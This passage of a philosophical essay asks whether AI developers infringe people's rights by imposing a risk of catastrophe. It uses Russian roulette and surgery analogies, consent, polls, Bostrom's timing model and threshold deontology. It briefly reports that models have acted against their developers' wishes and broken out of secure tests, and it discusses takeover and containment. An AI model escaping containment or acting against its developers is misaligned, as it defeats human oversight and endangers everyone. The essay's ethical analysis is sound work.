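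If risk means the real chance, the test imposed no risk of this kind on anyone, so there was no right to infringe and going ahead was not wrong as far as the atmosphere was concerned. The result is similar if risk depends on how different the world would have to be for the harm to happen, an approach that *Three conceptions of risk* compares with the normic one. The atmosphere could have ignited only if the laws of nature had been different.

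If risk depends on the evidence, the test did impose a very small risk. Suppose the evidence supported a one in a million chance of ignition. About 2.3 billion people were alive, so the expected number of deaths was 2,300, and on McCarthy's theory the project infringed the rights of everyone alive. Whether the test imposed a normic risk is less clear. Ignition would have meant that several excellent physicists had made a mistake, which would normally need explaining, but the physicists themselves had doubts about so complex an argument.

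The evidence-relative reading seems best. Suppose the Manhattan Project had exploded the bomb without first calculating whether it could ignite the atmosphere. The real chance of ignition would still have been zero, but the people in charge would have behaved far worse. They owed it to everyone else to find out what they could, and physics they didn't know wouldn't excuse their failure to do so, just as an empty chamber doesn't excuse someone who plays Russian roulette.

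It may already be settled, though nobody knows, whether current methods can control much more capable AI systems. If so, the objective chance that a particular model will cause a catastrophe may be close to zero or close to one. On the evidence-relative reading, developers could have imposed a risk even if every model turns out to be harmless and the objective chance of catastrophe was always close to zero.

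The physicists could at least work from a well-tested theory. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, it reported that the model was "probably not yet capable" of copying itself and gathering resources, and that more research was needed. Häggström finds this disturbingly similar to the end of the 1946 report. OpenAI had tests, but no theory that could rule out a takeover.

### Judging a risk with no record to go on

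Sceptics reply that evidence can't support a probability for something that has never happened. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Müller and Spielkamp distinguish frequencies, such as how often a coin lands heads, from expert surveys, which collect personal judgements about unprecedented events. They call the figures from such surveys falsely precise. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), which takes the danger seriously, also concedes that there is no objective probability and that estimates range from effectively zero to near certainty.

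More polling won't fix this. Kauk asked 241 language models the 2023 survey's question. Their median answer was 10%, and their answers varied far less than the researchers' had. But 18% of their explanations mentioned surveys, experts or forecasters, and Kauk thinks the models are probably repeating what people have already written. If so, their answers add no independent evidence.

The sceptics' objection rules out saying that developers infringe rights *because* the risk is 5% or 10%, but it is less clear that it helps the developers. To show that the risk to each person was below one in 100,000, a company would need to be more than 99.999% sure that its work would not kill that person. Without frequencies or a good theory, that confidence is harder to justify than a vague belief that the risk is substantial.

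We usually don't need to know the probability of harm to condemn an act. Suppose a man finds an old pistol in an attic and can't tell whether it is loaded. He doesn't know how often such pistols are loaded, so any probability he gave would be a guess. It would still be wrong for him to point it at a sleeping person and pull the trigger. Häggström similarly thinks developers must show that the risk is small before they deploy a model.

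Developers can't be required to justify themselves against every danger that somebody imagines, or nobody could ever try anything new. There must first be some positive evidence of danger. We know that pistols kill people, whereas no AI has ever taken over the world. But the recent break-ins show that models can act against their developers' wishes and get past the barriers meant to contain them, though not that a model could defeat every human attempt to stop it. That evidence seems enough to require developers to justify what they are doing, but not enough to settle on a number.

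### Several firms and one catastrophe

So far we have treated the developer as a single agent, but several firms are adding to the risk. The panel's lowest estimate implies that AI exposes each person to a risk of death of at least one in 12,500 by 2030. If the risk is exactly that and ten firms contribute equally, each firm imposes a risk of one in 125,000. This is below a threshold of one in 100,000, so on the High-Risk Thesis none of the firms infringes anyone's right, even though their combined risk is eight times the threshold.

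If we counted all the firms' risks together, a small firm's contribution might infringe everyone's rights only because of what its larger rivals had done. The two skiers case raises the same problem for fixed limits, except that here the acts are divided among different agents. McCarthy avoids the problem because he holds that each firm's share infringes a right, however small it is. Smith avoids it too, because splitting a risk among ten firms doesn't make a catastrophe any harder to explain.

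Firms also add to the risks that others impose. Christiano thinks even unreleased improvements are dangerous, because someone could steal a developer's methods and race ahead with them. Thomson can't dismiss the developer's contribution by blaming the thief, because she holds that a man infringed a mailman's right by making a remark that led his neighbour to shoot.

A firm may reply that if it stopped, somebody else would build the same thing. According to Marks, companies keep going because of commercial pressure and because they fear that "less responsible" competitors would otherwise get ahead. Suppose there is a queue of people waiting to play roulette on the sleeper, and anyone who leaves is replaced at once. If Ben leaves, the sleeper is no safer. But if Ben stays and pulls the trigger, he exposes the sleeper to a one in six chance of death, and the sleeper can complain about him in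 particular. A constraint on what each person may do still applies when other people are willing to break it.

Developers who fear worse competitors have a better argument than those who say that someone else will build advanced AI anyway. If a careful firm takes the place of a reckless one, or discovers safety methods that its rivals adopt, it may lower the total risk. Ben might likewise join the queue with a twelve-chamber revolver to keep out a man with a six-chamber one. That could justify firing, but Ben himself would still be putting the sleeper at risk, and he would need to be sure that the other man was next in the queue.

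## What could justify exposing everyone to catastrophic AI risk

Even if AI developers infringe everyone's right against risk, they may be justified, just as a dying person can be justified in taking an absent owner's medicine. Suppose a company is about to launch a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people at nearly every mental task, and the evidence supports a 1% chance that it will kill everyone. The simplest justification for launching it would be that everyone had agreed to the risk.

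### Asking eight billion people

Häggström at first finds it plausible that Altman needs Häggström's informed consent to risk his life, just as a doctor needs a patient's. But he doubts this rule can extend to projects that affect everybody. The closest comparison he finds is geoengineering, the deliberate alteration of the climate. Giving everyone a veto would stop any such project, just as it would stop driving in a town. Hansson, whom he cites, refuses to call anything less than a veto informed consent, because it "leaves individuals without the right to opt out".

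Häggström concludes that developers still need democratic consent. This would require elections in which AI risk was a central issue and voters understood it, and in 2025 he saw no sign of either. He would want such elections even if there were no danger of extinction, because advanced AI is likely to upend the labour market and transform society. In a later essay, *Full speed ahead!*, he asks for consent from "a solid majority of the world's population".

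Even if two thirds of the world voted to accept the risk, about 2.7 billion people would not have agreed to it. The majority can't waive those people's rights, just as the audience can't agree on behalf of the knife-thrower's assistant.

But a fair vote could settle who may judge whether the benefits of AI justify the risk. In the same way, people often accept that a legitimate government may build a nuclear power station they voted against, because they had a fair say and somebody had to decide. A vote on AI would not make the benefits any larger, and the minority could still complain if the majority kept them all.

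A national vote has authority only over that nation, so no election in the United States, which has about 4% of the world's people, could authorise a company in San Francisco to endanger a farmer in Kenya. Nobody has the means to hold a world referendum. The nearest realistic substitute is probably a treaty between governments that represent most of the world's people, though many of those governments are not democratic.

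### What polls and elections can show

In a late September 2026 poll of 2,140 US adults, 64% thought AI was developing too fast, including 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans, while 8% thought it was developing too slowly (Labow 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). In Pew Research Center's February figures, 63% thought it was developing too fast, 2% thought it was too slow, and 16% were unsure (*Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly*, 2026).

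These people have neither given nor refused consent. The pollsters asked them about the pace of AI development, not about a risk of death or what they might get in return for accepting it. A father who fears for his job might say "too fast" and still accept a small risk of extinction for a cure for his daughter's illness. Someone who thinks the pace is about right may never have heard that AI could kill everyone. People also give consent knowing that others will act on it, so a woman who tells a pollster that she approves of heart surgery has not agreed to an operation.

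Polls are better evidence about hypothetical consent. A developer who claims that people *would* agree if asked has to explain why so few want AI to develop faster. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that about eight in ten adults in the September poll said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. They might risk losing that control for something as valuable as a cure for cancer, but probably not for a better chatbot.

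The result of an ordinary election is weak evidence that voters consented to AI risk. In the same poll, 23% trusted the Democrats more to handle AI, 21% trusted the Republicans more, and 39% trusted neither. Voters who trust neither party on AI can't express that by choosing between them, and they may care more about taxes. Ortutay and Sanders report that President Trump has resisted a slowdown because he fears that China would gain an advantage. But voting for him doesn't imply accepting the risk, just as choosing a taxi firm doesn't imply agreeing to let the driver jump the gap in a bridge.

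A referendum on a specific proposal would be much better if voters knew the likely benefits, the range of risk estimates and who would control the system. They could agree to a risk that nobody can measure, as volunteers do in the first trial of a new drug. But volunteers can leave the trial if others fall ill, whereas nobody could withdraw after a superintelligence had taken control.

### Surgery instead of roulette

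The philosopher Nick Bostrom argues in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) that the risk may be worth taking for the sake of the people exposed to it. He thinks developing superintelligence is more like risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition than like Russian roulette. The condition he has in mind is ordinary mortality. About 170,000 people die every day, and he thinks a superintelligence could cure diseases and reverse ageing.

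In his simplest model, the average person has 40 years left to live. If a superintelligence lowered everybody's yearly risk of death to that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07%, people could expect to live for another 1,400 years. If launching it has a probability *x* of killing everyone at once, they can expect (1 − *x*) × 1,400 years, which is more than 40 as long as *x* is below about 97%. The limit is so high because the gain is so large. It would be 33% if AI added only 20 years to the average life.

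This model compares launching immediately with never launching. Bostrom also considers waiting while safety research reduces the risk, although people go on dying in the meantime. The table shows his results, assuming research cuts the remaining risk by 10% a year and people give each future year of life 3% less weight than the year before. The last column can be calculated from the other two.

| Risk of extinction if launched now | Best time to wait | Risk when launched |
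|---|---|---|
| 5% | None | 5% |
| 20% | 2.6 years | 15% |
| 50% | 11.3 years | 15% |
| 95% | 17.4 years | 15% |

On these assumptions, waiting is worthwhile only until the risk has fallen to about 15%. In Bostrom's more elaborate models, the best course is often to build the system quickly and then pause for a few months or years before using it widely, because researchers can learn most from studying the real system. He calls this "swift to harbor, slow to berth". This strategy depends on keeping the system safely contained during the pause, and models have already broken out of secure tests.

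Bostrom considers only the interests of people alive today, leaving future generations for later work, and says that his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy. Häggström thinks this lets Bostrom avoid responsibility for a reckless conclusion. Still, a developer would most clearly infringe the rights of people alive today. If the launch improved the prospects of all of them, the developer would have a justification that the roulette player lacks, since the sleeper gains nothing from the game. Frick's *ex ante* contractualism, which compares each person's prospects beforehand, might then permit the launch.

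### Operating on everyone at once

Surgeons normally need the patient's agreement. Commenting on a forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Jan Kulveit objected that Bostrom's surgery analogy leaves out the patient's preferences, as if a social planner decided when to operate. Bostrom replied that the patient presumably makes the final decision, and that analyzing the trade-offs can inform the decision whoever makes it.

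This is a fair defence of doing the calculations, but it means the calculations can't justify a developer in going ahead alone. A surgeon wrongs a competent adult by operating on her against her will, even if she lives ten years longer as a result. Häggström complains that Bostrom writes "not a word about consent". Doctors may operate without consent on an unconscious patient who would otherwise die before waking, but most people can say whether they want a superintelligence.

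People may also reject the bargain. Häggström thinks that if you asked the average person what risk of dying in an AI catastrophe they would accept for a chance to live to 1,000, they would think you were mad rather than answer 95%, or even 1%. Bostrom acknowledges that few people would toss a coin to decide whether to double their remaining lifespan or die immediately. He includes this caution in some of his models, where it lengthens the best delay but doesn't greatly change the overall pattern.

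Bostrom also points out that people who are old, sick or poor generally have more reason to want AI launched early. Suppose that AI would add 20 years to everyone's life if it didn't cause extinction. An 85-year-old with six years left would live longer on average if the risk of extinction were below 77%, but a 20-year-old with 60 years left would benefit only if it were below 25%. At a risk of 50%, launching would raise the 85-year-old's life expectancy from six more years to 13 and lower the 20-year-old's from 60 to 40.

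A closer analogy might therefore be a surgeon who can treat a dying man only by using a gas that could kill everyone in the hospital. The man's consent would not be enough to justify using the gas, however much he stood to gain.

It also matters whether there is a safer way to get the same cures. Bostrom accepts that a breakthrough against ageing, whether from less advanced AI or ordinary medical research, could make it worth waiting much longer for superintelligence. If specialised medical AI could find most of the same cures, launching a superintelligence to get them would be needlessly risky.

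### The careful developer

Some people defend Anthropic by arguing that a careful developer can lower the total risk. Critics reply that nobody may try to murder a man just because others are planning to, even by a method that is less likely to work. They think the defence treats breaking a ban as one more consequence to weigh, when a ban is meant to hold even if people can think of a good reason to break it. In *Mikhail Samin's Shortform*, Samin doubts that the public would be any less angry on learning that other companies were already putting everyone's lives at risk, because common ethical intuitions are often more deontological than the defence assumes.

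The critics are right about most breaches of a constraint. A surgeon who kills a patient for his organs, for example, sacrifices him for other people. But a careful developer claims to reduce the danger to the same people it exposes to risk. Suppose a lorry is about to hit a stranger, and Anna can save him only by giving him a shove that has a 1% chance of killing him. She may shove him, and justifying this doesn't require weighing one person's life against another's. If a company really did lower everyone's risk of death from 10% to 9%, it could defend itself to each person in the same way.

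It is much harder to show that the company lowers the risk. Suppose its rivals would impose a 10% risk of extinction without it. The company adds an independent risk of 2% but discovers safety methods that reduce its rivals' risk to 8%. The total risk is then 1 − (0.92 × 0.98), or 9.8%, slightly less than before. But suppose its success also makes its rivals hurry, so their risk falls only to 9%. The total is then 10.8%, and everyone would have been safer if the company had never existed. These two cases differ by one percentage point, while estimates of the risk range from effectively zero to near certainty. Unlike Anna, who can see the lorry, the company has to guess whether it lowers the risk, and it has a large financial stake in the answer.

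The defence also depends on there being a race. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith announced a move to Anthropic to help design the character of its model, Claude. Carlsmith believes that AI's current benefits wouldn't justify the risk if companies weren't racing, and so supports strong, coordinated limits on development. That seems to be the right conclusion for anyone who relies on this defence. A company that would be wrong to keep developing AI without a race ought to help end the race, for example by supporting laws that bind every developer and promising to stop if its rivals do.

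Ortutay and Sanders report that leaders of the companies building the most advanced models have called for a slowdown so that regulation can catch up. This is some evidence of good faith, though a promise to stop on definite terms would be stronger evidence. Critics of Anthropic think it could do more good by closing down and saying publicly that its work might kill everyone. Its defenders doubt that the other companies would change course. They may be right, but if they treat the race as inevitable, they overlook that governments could ban the largest training runs.

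### Paying for a 1% risk

A developer could instead try to compensate people for the risk. At $142,000 per person for a 1% risk, compensating the roughly 340 million people in the United States alone would cost about $48 trillion, or around one and a half times the country's annual GDP.

Even that might not be enough, because the payment people would accept needn't rise in proportion to the risk. Someone might accept $14.20 for a one in a million risk of death but refuse $142,000 for a 1% risk, and hardly anyone would agree to certain death for $14.2 million. The developer could reduce the total by basing the value of a life in each country on what people there can afford to pay for safety. If that value were $200,000 in a poor country, the developer would owe each person there only $2,000 for a 1% risk, but being poor doesn't weaken a person's right to life.

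Compensating people only after a catastrophe can't work if everyone dies, and it would fail almost as badly if most people survived. If AI killed a tenth of the world's population, the developer would owe about $11 quadrillion for the 800 million dead, roughly a hundred times the world's annual output.

The benefits of AI might serve as compensation. If AI made each person $5,000 a year richer, someone who lived for another 30 years would gain $150,000, slightly more than the price of the risk. But someone with six years left would gain only $30,000, unless AI also extended their life. The developer would also have to commit before the launch to sharing the benefits, or people would bear the risk in return for benefits it could later decide to keep.

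### What a threshold deontologist would need to know

Everyone's life might be at stake whether or not superintelligence is launched, so a threshold deontologist can't lift the constraint just by saying that enough is at stake. Suppose a launch has a probability *p* of killing everyone and otherwise saves everyone from an early death. If the developer must expect to save *k* lives for each person it expects to kill, then 1 − *p* must be at least *k* × *p*. The highest permissible risk is therefore 1/(*k* + 1).

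| Lives to save for each person killed | Highest permissible risk of extinction |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 2 | 33% |
| 50 | 2% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% |

If the threshold is 1,000 lives, saving everyone alive can't justify a 1% risk of extinction. That risk amounts to 80 million expected deaths, so justifying it would require saving 80 billion people, and only about 8 billion are alive. Aaronson's limit of 2% corresponds to a threshold of about 49 lives. Bostrom's limit of 97% is higher than any in the table because he counts years of life, so a person who gains 1,360 years counts for much more than one who loses 40. Most deontologists would reject counting this way, since they don't think anyone may kill one person to give another a very long life.

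Developers don't intend to kill anyone, so a low threshold may be appropriate, as it is for driving. With a threshold of two lives, a 1% risk passes easily. But the table only compares launching with never launching, and a developer also has to show that it shouldn't wait to launch.

About 62 million people die each year. Suppose that launching now would save everyone who would otherwise die in the next year, and that each person the launch kills counts as two. Waiting a year is better if it reduces the risk of extinction by more than 0.39 percentage points, which is 62 million divided by 16 billion (twice the world's population). If the risk is 10% and a year of research would cut it by a tenth, waiting removes one percentage point, so the developer should wait. If the risk is 1%, the same research removes 0.1 points, and the developer may launch. If each person killed counts as 50, the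 developer should wait in both cases.

These calculations favour the developer by assuming that a superintelligence would prevent every death immediately and that nothing safer could prevent any of them. If it had only an even chance of working that well, the expected number of lives lost to a year's delay would halve, and a smaller improvement in safety would justify waiting.

A threshold deontologist would therefore want to know how large the risk is, which benefits depend on this system, and how much safer more research would make it. Nobody has reliable answers yet, and the company hoping to profit from the launch shouldn't be the only one to judge them.

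A release that noticeably adds to the risk of extinction is even harder to justify if the new model only writes code or drafts letters slightly better than the last one. The developer could count a future cure for ageing as a benefit of the release, on the grounds that each such model is a step towards it, but it would then also have to count the risks of all the later models needed to reach that cure.
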